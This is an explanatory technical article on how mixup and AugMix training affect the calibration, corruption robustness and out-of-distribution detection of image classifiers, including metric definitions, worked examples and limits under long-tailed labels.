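# Mixup and AugMix for calibration, robustness and out-of-distribution detection, and their limits when labels are skewed

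## Confidence, shifted inputs and skewed labels: what is measured

Mixup and AugMix are methods for training neural networks to classify images. Both work mainly by changing the training data and leave the network's architecture alone. Mixup blends two training examples and their labels. AugMix, which Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues introduced in *AUGMIX* (2019), blends several distorted versions of one image and keeps that image's label. Researchers adopted both methods as ways that need little extra computation to make a classifier's confidence match how often it is right and to reduce its errors on inputs unlike the training data, which ordinary training often fails to do.

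Calibration, robustness and out-of-distribution detection are different goals, with different test sets and measures. Training data outside the laboratory also rarely has equal numbers of examples for every class, and most of the usual measures are averages that common classes can dominate.

### From raw scores to confidence

A classifier for $K$ classes produces $K$ raw scores, one per class, which the field calls logits. The softmax function converts the scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

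$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph scores of 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox. Softmax converts these scores to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%. The classifier predicts cat, and its confidence is the probability of that class, about 84%.

The formula does not guarantee that the classifier is right on 84% of such photographs. The figure tends to be too high, largely because of the training target. In standard training, each image has a label that puts all the probability on one class. The usual loss, which training minimizes, is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to that class. The loss is 0.105 at 90% and 0.010 at 99%, and it reaches zero only at 100%, which no finite scores can produce. So even when a network classifies nearly every training image correctly, training can still lower the loss by pushing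 the scores further apart. Confidence then also rises on new images, where the network still makes mistakes.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, documented this for the convolutional networks of their day. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they compared LeNet, a 5-layer design from the 1990s, with a 110-layer residual network. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.85 percentage points for LeNet and 16.53 for the residual network, although the residual network was more accurate. They linked the overconfidence to greater depth and width, batch normalisation (a step that rescales signals inside the network) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but said they could not claim causality. During one phase of a training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the logarithmic loss on the test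 images got worse, because the predicted probabilities were becoming less accurate.

### Calibration and its error measures

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that predictions made at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Write $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat{P}$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration then means

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

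Nobody can check this exactly on a finite test set, since hardly any two predictions share precisely the same confidence. The usual workaround is to sort the predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by how many of the $n$ predictions fall into each bin $B_m$:

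$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \bigr|$$

Take 100 predictions that fall into two bins:

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08, which some papers write as 8%.

Both bins here are overconfident. If the confidence in the second row fell to 0.55 while its accuracy stayed at 0.60, the classifier would be underconfident in that bin, but the ECE would still be 0.08 because it uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy. A training method that lowers confidence can lower it too far and make an overconfident classifier underconfident, and the ECE alone doesn't distinguish the two.

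The choice of bins also affects the measured calibration error. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while Hendrycks and colleagues put 100 predictions into each bin in the AugMix experiments. Small differences in calibration error between papers therefore mean little.

Two other measures are common. The root-mean-square calibration error squares each bin's gap, averages the squares and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. In the table's example it is 0.084. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, which is coded as 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. It penalises vague predictions as well as miscalibrated ones.

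Vague predictions need a separate penalty because a perfectly calibrated classifier can be useless. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) give the extreme example of a classifier that returns the overall share of each class for every input. Its probabilities are correct on average but carry no information about each image.

### Temperature scaling

The simplest way to correct miscalibration, without changing the trained network, is to divide all its raw scores by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax step. With $T = 2$, the cat photograph's scores of 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become about 63%, 23% and 14%. Confidence drops by 21 points, but the prediction is still cat. Dividing every score by the same positive number never changes which is largest, so accuracy stays the same for any positive $T$.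 A temperature below 1 raises confidence, so the method can also correct an underconfident network.

To find $T$, an engineer freezes the network and searches for the temperature that gives the lowest logarithmic loss on labelled images the network did not train on. The search takes a fraction of a second because it fits only one number. In experiments by Guo and colleagues, the fitted temperature cut the ECE of a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet (about 1.2 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes) from 5.48% to 1.86%. When they gave each class its own multiplier, the fitted multipliers were nearly identical, which suggests that most of the miscalibration on these balanced datasets was overconfidence common to all classes.

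Because temperature scaling is so easy to apply, any new training method meant to improve calibration should be compared with standard training plus temperature scaling. But Guo and colleagues state that temperature scaling relies on an assumption that the held-out images and the images the model classifies later come from the same distribution.

### Corrupted inputs and unfamiliar inputs

That assumption can fail in two ways that call for opposite responses. A corrupted input is an image of a known class degraded by noise, blur, bad weather or heavy compression. As Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for detection methods, a dog in a blurred photograph is still a dog. The classifier should label it as one, with lower confidence if blur makes errors more likely. An unfamiliar input belongs to none of the training classes. A classifier that knows only airplanes,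 birds, trucks and seven other classes has no correct label for an apple, so it should flag the picture and withhold a label.

Papers use the term "out-of-distribution" differently. Ovadia and colleagues apply it to both shifted inputs and unfamiliar classes, whereas Zhang and colleagues reserve "out-of-distribution detection" for finding unfamiliar classes. Reported gains in "out-of-distribution robustness" may therefore come only from tests on blurred images of familiar classes.

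For corrupted inputs the field has a standard set of tests. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet and applied 15 algorithmic corruptions to them:

- noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog, brightness
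- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression

ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet test images at five severities each, which makes 75 corrupted versions of the set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same to the 32-by-32-pixel test images of CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 100. Hendrycks and colleagues, citing the ImageNet-C benchmark, report that models of the time had an error rate of 22% on the uncorrupted ImageNet test images and 64% on the corrupted ones.

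Hendrycks and Dietterich specified that networks should not train on the benchmark's corruptions, because the aim is to measure how well a network copes with distortions it has not seen. They allowed training with other distortions and asked researchers to say clearly if they had used the benchmark's own. It is hard to decide how much the other distortions must differ from those in the test set, since training on one kind of blur helps a network handle another.

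Papers differ in how they report errors on corrupted images and in which severity levels they test. On ImageNet-C, researchers usually report the mean corruption error, which divides a network's errors on each corruption by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012, and then averages over the 15 types. ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network, scored 76.7 in the original paper, which means it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it misclassified 76.7% of the images. On the CIFAR versions, Hendrycks and colleagues average the plain error rates. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses only the highest of the five severity levels, following earlier work on adapting networks after deployment, so its error rates are not directly comparable with those in papers that average over all five.

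A network that makes fewer errors on clean images will usually make fewer on corrupted ones too, so a lower corruption error doesn't always mean the network is more robust. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also measured how much each network's error rose from clean to corrupted images. On this relative measure, they found negligible change between AlexNet and the much more accurate residual networks that followed.

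### Calibration when the images get worse

An ideal classifier would lose confidence at the same rate as it loses accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues tested this with a 20-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 and 80 corrupted versions of the test set (16 corruption types, one more than the standard list, at five severities). Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the corruption grew. For the untreated network, the ECE was 0.288 or higher on the worst quarter of the corrupted versions. Temperature scaling lowered this threshold to 0.180, still far above the ECE it achieves on clean images.

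The temperature comes from clean held-out images, so it corrects the network's overconfidence on those images. Under corruption, accuracy falls faster than confidence, and the fixed temperature doesn't account for the new gap. In the same study, an ensemble that averages the probabilities of ten independently trained networks did better, reducing the figure to 0.110. On a dataset of advertising clicks, with shift simulated by scrambling some input features, temperature scaling made the probabilities slightly worse than leaving them alone.

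Hendrycks and colleagues found the same deterioration with a different measure. Across four network designs with standard training, the root-mean-square calibration error averaged 5.7% on clean CIFAR-10 and 23.0% on CIFAR-10-C. The two studies used different networks and bins, so the effect is unlikely to be an accident of one set-up. Calibration on clean images is therefore a poor guide to calibration on corrupted ones, and claims about a training method should rest on tests of both.

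### Scoring a detector of unfamiliar inputs

Calibration has no meaning for an unfamiliar input, because no prediction about it can be right. A detector gives every input a score, and the less the scores of known and unfamiliar inputs overlap, the better the detector. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the simplest detector, which uses the classifier's confidence as the score and treats low confidence as a sign that the input is unfamiliar.

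The standard summary is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random known input scores above a random unfamiliar one. Suppose three known images get confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unfamiliar ones get 0.7 and 0.5. The known image has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

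The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a badly overconfident network can still do well on it. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC for telling the noise from real digits was still 90%, because most real digits got even higher confidence. A method can also bring confidence into line with accuracy without improving detection, and can even make detection worse if the scores of known and unfamiliar inputs overlap more as a result.

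A deployed detector also needs a threshold, and the false-positive rate at 95% true positives (FPR@95) describes its performance at one threshold. There are two versions of this metric. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), "positive" means known, so the threshold accepts 95% of known inputs, and the false-positive rate is the share of unfamiliar inputs it also accepts. Zhang and colleagues call the unfamiliar inputs positive, so their threshold catches 95% of those, and the false-positive rate is the share of known inputs that the detector flags by mistake. Lower is better in both, but the same detector can get quite different numbers. Swapping the two labels and reversing the sign of the score leaves the AUROC unchanged, so it doesn't depend on which inputs are called positive.

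### Skewed labels

Training data has skewed labels when a few common classes hold most of the examples and many rare classes hold few. Such data is also called long-tailed or imbalanced. The imbalance factor, also called the imbalance ratio, is the size of the largest class divided by the size of the smallest. According to Yuan (2026), in *Mini-batch Sampling Strategies for Long-Tailed Image Classification*, it usually ranges from 10 to more than 1,000 in real datasets.

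Most experiments create the skew artificially. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images in each of its 100 classes, and researchers turn it into CIFAR-100-LT by removing some of the images. At an imbalance factor of 100, the largest class keeps all 500 images and the smallest keeps 5. Each class is about 4.5% smaller than the one before it, so a class halfway down the ranking has around 50 images and the whole training set has 10,847. The test set keeps its 100 images per class, as *No One Left Behind* (2023) describes.

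Networks learn from small random batches. Yuan calculates that, in a skewed dataset, a batch of 128 images contains on average 5.9 from the largest class and 0.059 from the smallest, so about 94% of batches contain no images from the smallest class. With ordinary sampling, a 32-layer residual network reached 39.7% accuracy over all classes and 10.8% on the rare ones.

The overall figure gives every class equal weight here because the test set is balanced. If the test data has the same skew as the training data, rare classes barely affect the average. For example, a test set might have 950 images from common classes and 50 from rare ones. If the classifier is right on 90% of the common images, at 90% confidence, and on 20% of the rare ones, at 80% confidence, its overall accuracy is 86.5%. Confidence exceeds accuracy by 60 points on the rare images, but they make up only 5% of the data, so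 the ECE is 0.03. Both overall numbers look respectable even though the classifier is nearly useless on the rare classes.

Even on a balanced test set, the ECE can miss miscalibration because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin. Suppose 100 predictions share a confidence of 80%. Eighty of the images come from common classes, and the classifier gets 74 of them right; twenty come from rare classes, and it gets 6 right. Overall accuracy is 80%, so the bin's gap is zero. Yet the classifier is underconfident by 12.5 points on the common images and overconfident by 50 points on the rare ones. Temperature scaling can't fix this, since a single temperature moves the confidence of every prediction in the same direction, and any setting that helps the rare classes makes the common ones more underconfident.

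The limiting case is the useless classifier that Ovadia and colleagues describe, which always returns the class shares as its predicted probabilities. On data with the skew of CIFAR-100-LT, it would assign every image to the largest class at 4.6% confidence and be right 4.6% of the time. Its ECE would therefore be zero, even though it would misclassify every image from the other 99 classes.

Computing metrics separately for each class works well enough for accuracy, but calibration is harder to estimate this way. With 100 test images per class and 15 bins, a bin holds fewer than seven predictions on average, so the measured gap between confidence and accuracy is largely noise. Yuan reports accuracy for common, medium and rare groups of classes. The same grouping provides enough predictions for a usable calibration estimate, though a group's average can still hide a class that fails badly.

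## How mixup and AugMix change the training data and the loss

Mixup and AugMix both blend pixels, but they affect the network's confidence differently because they use different labels, and the label determines how much confidence training rewards. Mixup splits the label of each blended image between two classes, while AugMix keeps single-class labels and penalises the network when its predictions for distorted copies of the same photograph differ.

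### Mixup: two images, two labels

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, set out to fix a weakness of standard training: it checks the network only at the training examples, which a large network can simply memorise. Mixup creates new examples between them. It takes two random training examples, $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, and forms

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

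The image $x$ is a list of pixel values, and the label $y$ is a list of probabilities, with 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The mixing weight $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1 drawn from a Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution, and the user chooses $\alpha$.

Suppose the first image shows a cat, the second shows a dog, and $\lambda$ is 0.7. A pixel with a brightness of 200 in the cat image and 100 in the dog image becomes 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. The mixed image looks like a double exposure in which the cat is more visible. Its label is 70% cat and 30% dog.

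The loss is the cross-entropy between this soft label and the network's predicted probabilities, $-\sum_k \tilde{y}_k \log p_k$. With a one-class label, this is the ordinary logarithmic loss. For the blend it is $-0.7 \log p_{\text{cat}} - 0.3 \log p_{\text{dog}}$, which gives:

| Predicted cat | Predicted dog | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.389 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.765 |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
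| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |

The loss is lowest when the prediction equals the label. The cat's raw score then exceeds the dog's by $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, and any wider gap increases the loss. With a one-class label, however, a wider gap always reduces the loss.

Mixup takes only a few lines of code, which load one batch of images, shuffle a copy of it and blend the two. The published code draws a single blending weight $\lambda$ for the whole batch. The pairs and the weight change with each batch, so the network rarely trains on the same blend twice.

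Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also tried blending three or more images, which took more computation and brought no further gain. Blending only images of the same class didn't produce mixup's gains, so the benefit can't come merely from more varied images.

Because both equations use the same $\lambda$, a network that fitted every blend perfectly would change its prediction linearly as one image fades into another. The original paper argues that this linear behaviour reduces erratic predictions away from the training examples. In a test on blends of CIFAR-10 images, the mixup-trained network predicted a class that belonged to neither image less often than a network trained without mixup. This confirms that training had the intended effect, but the test favours mixup because only the mixup-trained network had been trained on blends.

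### What the parameter α does

The Beta$(\alpha, \alpha)$ distribution is symmetric around 0.5, and $\alpha$ controls how far $\lambda$ tends to fall from 0.5. With $\alpha$ close to zero, almost every $\lambda$ is close to 0 or 1, so each blend is practically one of the original images and mixup is nearly the same as standard training. With $\alpha = 1$, every value of $\lambda$ is equally likely. With a large $\alpha$, most blends are close to half and half.

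Zhang, Cisse and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$ on the CIFAR datasets. On ImageNet they found that values between 0.1 and 0.4 worked, while large values led to underfitting, where the network fits even its training data poorly. No single setting suits every dataset, and mixup results obtained with different values of $\alpha$ come from quite different amounts of mixing.

### Mixup as shrinkage plus noise

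In *On Mixup Regularization*, Carratino, Cissé and colleagues (2020) rewrote mixup to show its average effect on the labels. A blend of 30% cat and 70% dog is the same whichever image comes first, and both orders are equally likely. They can therefore always treat the image with the larger weight as the main image without changing the average loss. The main image's weight, $\theta$, lies between 0.5 and 1, and its average is $\bar{\theta}$.

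The next step is to average over all the partners and weights that a main image $i$ can get. The average partner is the mean training image $\bar{x}$, with the mean label $\bar{y}$. So the main image and its label become, on average,

$$x'_i = \bar{x} + \bar{\theta}(x_i - \bar{x}), \qquad y'_i = \bar{y} + \bar{\theta}(y_i - \bar{y})$$

Each blend differs from this average by a random amount whose mean is zero. Mixup is therefore equivalent to shrinking every image towards the mean image and every label towards the mean label, then adding zero-mean noise to both. This identity is exact and holds for any network and any loss. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) restates it, calling the shrinking "data transformation" and the noise "random perturbation".

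Take ten classes of equal size and $\alpha = 1$. The average kept weight $\bar{\theta}$ is then 0.75, and the mean label gives each class 0.1. The average target for the true class is

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.775$$

and each of the other nine classes gets 0.025. The blend of 70% cat and 30% dog fits this description too. Relative to the average target for a cat, its label has 0.075 less for cat, 0.275 more for dog and 0.025 less for each of the other eight classes. These differences are the noise, and they add up to zero.

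The formula in Carratino and colleagues gives the average kept weight for any $\alpha$:

| α | Average kept weight | Average target for the true class, ten equal classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| 0.4 | 0.840 | 0.856 |
| 0.8 | 0.772 | 0.795 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| 8 | 0.598 | 0.638 |

The kept weight approaches 1 as $\alpha$ goes to zero and 0.5 as $\alpha$ grows without limit.

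The shrunken labels are the same as those of an older technique, label smoothing, which takes a fixed share $\varepsilon$ of the probability away from the true class and spreads it over all classes. Smoothing with $\varepsilon = 1 - \bar{\theta}$, spread according to the mean label, gives exactly $y'_i$. A common choice is $\varepsilon = 0.1$. With ten equal classes this sets the target for the true class to 0.91, almost the same as mixup with $\alpha = 0.2$. (If the classes differ in size, the mean label favours the common ones, which matters for rare classes.)

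Smoothed labels lower confidence for the same reason as the 70/30 label did. If the target is 0.775 for the true class and 0.025 for each of the others, the loss is lowest when the true class's score exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.775/0.025)$, or about 3.4, and a larger gap would increase the loss. For linear classifiers, Carratino and colleagues proved that smoothing raises the average entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread probability across the classes. The proof makes the mild assumption that the unsmoothed predictions are on average less spread out than the overall class shares.

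Mixup does more than smooth labels, though, because the noise in the label depends on the noise in the image. If the two were independent, the label noise would average out, since cross-entropy is linear in the label, and training would amount to label smoothing on noisy images. In mixup, the label gives more weight to "dog" exactly when the blended image contains more of the dog image, so the network can learn to predict the proportions from the blend.

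Carratino and colleagues studied the effect of this linked noise by approximating the loss for small amounts of noise. One of the resulting penalties pulls the network's slope (how fast its scores change as the pixels change) towards the slope of a linear model fitted to the same data. This penalty fades where the predicted probabilities are close to 0 or 1, but the shrunken labels keep predictions away from those extremes, so the penalty stays active even on easy images. Because the noise in mixup is not actually small, they checked the approximation by training a small network on CIFAR-10 with the approximate loss. Its training and test curves were similar to those of real mixup, although they had to drop one term that made the computation unstable.

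Under this decomposition, the network learns to map shrunken images to shrunken labels, but after training it receives ordinary images. Carratino and colleagues therefore proposed shrinking each test image towards the mean image in the same way and then reversing the shrinkage on the network's scores. When all classes have the same size, this reversal has the same effect on the probabilities as dividing the scores by $\bar{\theta}$, which is temperature scaling with a temperature of 0.75 at $\alpha = 1$ and raises confidence. The analysis suggests that a mixup-trained network may be underconfident on ordinary images, and it provides a temperature for correcting this.

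### AugMix: several distortions, one label

AugMix needs only one photograph at a time. With the default settings of Hendrycks and colleagues, it produces a distorted copy as follows:

1. Draw three random weights that add up to 1. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two weights.
2. Build three chains of distortions, each starting from the original image. For each chain, pick three operations at random and apply only the first, the first two or all three, with equal probability. Each operation that comes in degrees gets a random strength, such as a rotation by 2 or −15 degrees.
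3. Multiply the result of each chain by its weight and add the three images pixel by pixel.
4. Draw another weight $m$ between 0 and 1 from a Beta distribution, and blend $m$ parts of the original image with $1 - m$ parts of the mixture.

For example, suppose the chain weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $m$ is 0.6. The original photograph makes up 60% of the final image, and the three chains contribute 20%, 12% and 8%. All four images show the same cat, so the label stays "cat".

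Networks tend to memorise the particular distortions they train on, so the distortions need to vary. A long chain of operations provides variety but soon makes the image hardly resemble a photograph. AugMix gets variety by blending the outputs of several short chains, then blends the result with the original image to keep it close to the original.

The operations come from AutoAugment, an earlier method that searched for good combinations of distortions. They include rotating, shifting and shearing the image, reducing its number of brightness levels (posterizing) and inverting its bright pixels (solarizing). Hendrycks and colleagues left out five AutoAugment operations because they overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C:

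- contrast
- colour
- brightness
- sharpness
- Cutout, which blanks out part of the image

AugMix also uses no operation that adds noise or blur. This follows the benchmark's rule that networks should not train on the test corruptions, but some augmented images can still resemble them. For instance, an average of several slightly shifted copies of a photograph looks somewhat blurred.

Software libraries don't always keep to these exclusions. According to MosaicML's documentation, its version of AugMix includes colour, brightness, contrast and sharpness operations. A network trained with that version has been trained on distortions close to some of those in ImageNet-C, so its score there would not be comparable with the published ones. The documentation also warns that AugMix puts a heavy load on the processor that prepares the images and can multiply training time by 1.1 to 10, depending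 on the hardware and the model. Mixup adds less computation than AugMix.

### The consistency loss

For every training photograph, AugMix makes two distorted copies with separate random draws. The network then predicts class probabilities for the original and for both copies. Call these $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$. The loss has two terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(p_0, y) + \gamma \, \text{JS}(p_0; p_1; p_2)$$

The first is the ordinary logarithmic loss, and it uses only the prediction for the undistorted photograph. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much the three predictions disagree, and the fixed number $\gamma$ sets its strength. The divergence compares each prediction with the average of all three, $M = (p_0 + p_1 + p_2)/3$:

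$$\text{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\bigl(\text{KL}[p_0 \| M] + \text{KL}[p_1 \| M] + \text{KL}[p_2 \| M]\bigr)$$

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another: $\text{KL}[p \| M] = \sum_k p_k \log(p_k / M_k)$.

Suppose there are only two classes, cat and dog, and the photograph shows a cat. The network gives probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) for the original, (0.8, 0.2) for the first copy and (0.4, 0.6) for the second. Their average is (0.7, 0.3).

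| Image | Prediction (cat, dog) | KL from the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.116 |
| First copy | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.026 |
| Second copy | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.192 |

The mean of the last column is about 0.111 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence can't exceed the logarithm of the number of classes, which is 0.693 here, so one badly distorted copy can't dominate the loss.

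The network misclassifies the second copy, but this doesn't affect the first term of the loss, which depends only on the original's 0.9 for cat. Only the divergence penalizes the mistake, because the second copy's prediction differs from the other two. The divergence measures how much the predictions differ, not whether they are right, so it would also be zero if all three were (0.5, 0.5). The first term uses the correct label and, as in standard training, keeps falling as the network's confidence in that label rises.

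Hendrycks and colleagues found that comparing the original with one distorted copy worked less well than using two, and that a third copy added only a marginal gain. On ImageNet, changing settings such as the number and length of the chains made little difference to the corruption error.

AugMix differs from mixup mainly in the target. Mixup changes the label, so a network that fits its training data splits its prediction between the classes in a blended image. AugMix keeps the original label and trains the network to give the same prediction for a photograph and its distorted copies. *TreemapMix* (Bassam, Garbers and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a method for combining more than two images, also distinguishes augmentations that preserve the label from those that mix it. Because AugMix's targets still assign 100% to the original class, it can affect confidence only through the consistency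 term.

AugMix users must know which distortions leave the class unchanged, and the operations above make sense only for images. Mixup needs only inputs that can be averaged, and Zhang, Cisse and colleagues also applied it to speech spectrograms and tabular data.

### When a blend resembles a real example

Averaging two images can produce one that looks like an example of a different class. Guo, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *MixUp as Locally Linear Out-Of-Manifold Regularization*, show blends of handwritten digits in which a 1 laid over a 5 looks like an 8. Mixup labels the blend half 1 and half 5, while the training set contains real 8s that look much the same. Guo et al. call this conflict manifold intrusion, after the "data manifold", the set of all valid inputs within the much larger space of possible pixel values.

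Intrusion harms training because the labels conflict. The network can't output both "8" and "half 1, half 5" for nearly identical images, so it fits at least one of the labels badly. Guo, Mao and Zhang believe that intrusion explains much of the damage from a badly chosen $\alpha$. As evidence, they report that mixup lowered performance at some values of $\alpha$ when they trained on a fifth of CIFAR-100. But a larger $\alpha$ also softens the labels and produces more blends that look like no real image, so the result doesn't isolate intrusion as the cause. Intrusion is probably a greater danger for simple line drawings than for photographs, since a blend of two photographs rarely looks like another real photograph. Their remedy, AdaMixUp, trains an additional network to choose mixing weights that avoid intrusion.

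AugMix can run into the same problem even though it doesn't mix classes. Hendrycks and colleagues show a photograph of a bird that appears to change species when an operation alters its colours. If AugMix included that operation, the consistency loss would train the network to treat the two species as one. They also applied AugMix on top of mixup, which raised one network's error on CIFAR-10-C to 13.3%, compared with 11.2% for AugMix alone. They suggest that more frequent intrusion may be the reason, but they did not test this.

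### Related methods and current recipes

Several later methods vary what they mix:

- **CutMix** pastes a rectangular patch of one image into another and divides the label according to the patch's area.
- **Manifold mixup** blends the signals of two images at a layer inside the network, along with their labels.
- **PixMix** mixes training images with fractals and other synthetic patterns and keeps the original label.
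- **NoisyMix** combines AugMix and its consistency loss with a form of mixup that blends images or their internal signals and adds noise to them.

Mixup and CutMix are now routine in image-classification training. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists eight training recipes from timm, a widely used library of image models. All eight include mixup and seven include CutMix, but AugMix is not listed in any of them. According to *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025), the best image classifiers that PyTorch distributes were also trained with both mixup and CutMix.

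These recipes often apply the mixing to every batch. *Interpolation between Convolution and Attention via K-Nearest Neighbors* (2026) calls this "established practice" and chooses at random between mixup with $\alpha = 0.8$ and CutMix with $\alpha = 1$. *Masked Swingers* (2026) uses the same settings to fine-tune networks on ImageNet. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) instead applies CutMix with a probability of 60% and does not use mixup.

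All three recipes add label smoothing, so they soften the labels twice. On ImageNet's 1,000 classes, smoothing with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ alone sets the target for the true class at about 0.90. Mixup with $\alpha = 0.8$ then lowers the average target to about 0.69. If a network trained this way is underconfident, mixup is only one possible cause, and separating the causes takes an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time.

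## The case that mixing improves both confidence and robustness

Training with one-class labels pushes a network towards certainty even when the photograph is blurred or ambiguous. Temperature scaling lowers the excess confidence after training. Supporters of mixing argue that it prevents the excess from building up, without a larger network or a separate correction step. Mixing also trains the network on many images between and around the original ones, which should help it with inputs that differ slightly from the training data.

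Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019) made this argument for mixup in *On Mixup Training* and ran the main experiments supporting it. They tracked the confidence and accuracy of VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, as it trained on CIFAR-100. With standard training, the network began underconfident but ended up overconfident, because its confidence kept rising after its accuracy levelled off. With mixup, confidence and accuracy stayed much closer together. They concluded that one-class labels probably contribute to the overconfidence of modern networks, and recommended mixup wherever predictive uncertainty matters.

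### Mixup's calibration tests

The experiments covered several kinds of data and network:

- STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with VGG-16
- CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with VGG-16 and a 34-layer residual network
- Fashion-MNIST, small grey pictures of clothing, with an 18-layer residual network
- ImageNet, with ResNet-50 and the deeper ResNeXt-101
- three collections of short texts, with a small convolutional network

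Blending two sentences word by word produces nonsense, so for text they blended the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network.

Besides the ECE, they measured an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy and weights each gap by the bin's confidence:

$$\text{OE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \text{conf}(B_m) \, \max\bigl(\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m),\, 0\bigr)$$

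For the earlier example of 100 predictions in two bins, the overconfidence error is 0.070. If confidence in the second bin drops from 0.65 to 0.55, the bin becomes underconfident and no longer adds to this error, which falls to 0.057 while the ECE stays at 0.08.

Thulasidasan and colleagues compared mixup with standard training and with two other methods that discourage certainty without blending images. These were label smoothing and entropy regularisation, which adds a penalty to the loss when the network concentrates its probability on few classes. On the smaller image datasets, all three methods generally improved calibration over standard training, and mixup generally did best. Mixup also reduced both error measures on all three text collections.

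The result depends heavily on $\alpha$, which controls how evenly mixup blends the two images. The ECE was lowest for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4. Larger values kept reducing the overconfidence error but raised the ECE, because the networks became underconfident. Results for an 18-layer residual network show how much the setting matters:

| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE |
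| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 95.12% | 2.3% | 78.28% | 4.9% |
| Mixup, α = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.16% | 1.9% | 79.57% | 3.5% |
| Mixup, α = 1 | 96.04% | 10.0% | 79.54% | 9.1% |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 95.51% | 8.9% | 79.08% | 6.6% |

With a well-chosen $\alpha$, mixup improved both accuracy and calibration, though the calibration gain was only 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.4 on CIFAR-100. With $\alpha = 1$, the value Zhang, Cisse and colleagues had used on these datasets, the ECE was about four times that of standard training on CIFAR-10 and nearly twice on CIFAR-100. Accuracy hardly differed between the two mixup settings, so tuning $\alpha$ for accuracy alone could easily produce a badly calibrated network. Label smoothing also made this network's calibration worse. The network was only mildly overconfident to begin with, so softer labels had little to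 correct.

On ImageNet, mixup was better calibrated than label smoothing with ResNeXt-101 but not with ResNet-50, one of the most common networks for that dataset. Mixup was also about 0.4 points more accurate than the other methods, so with ResNet-50 the reason to prefer it over the simpler label smoothing was accuracy.

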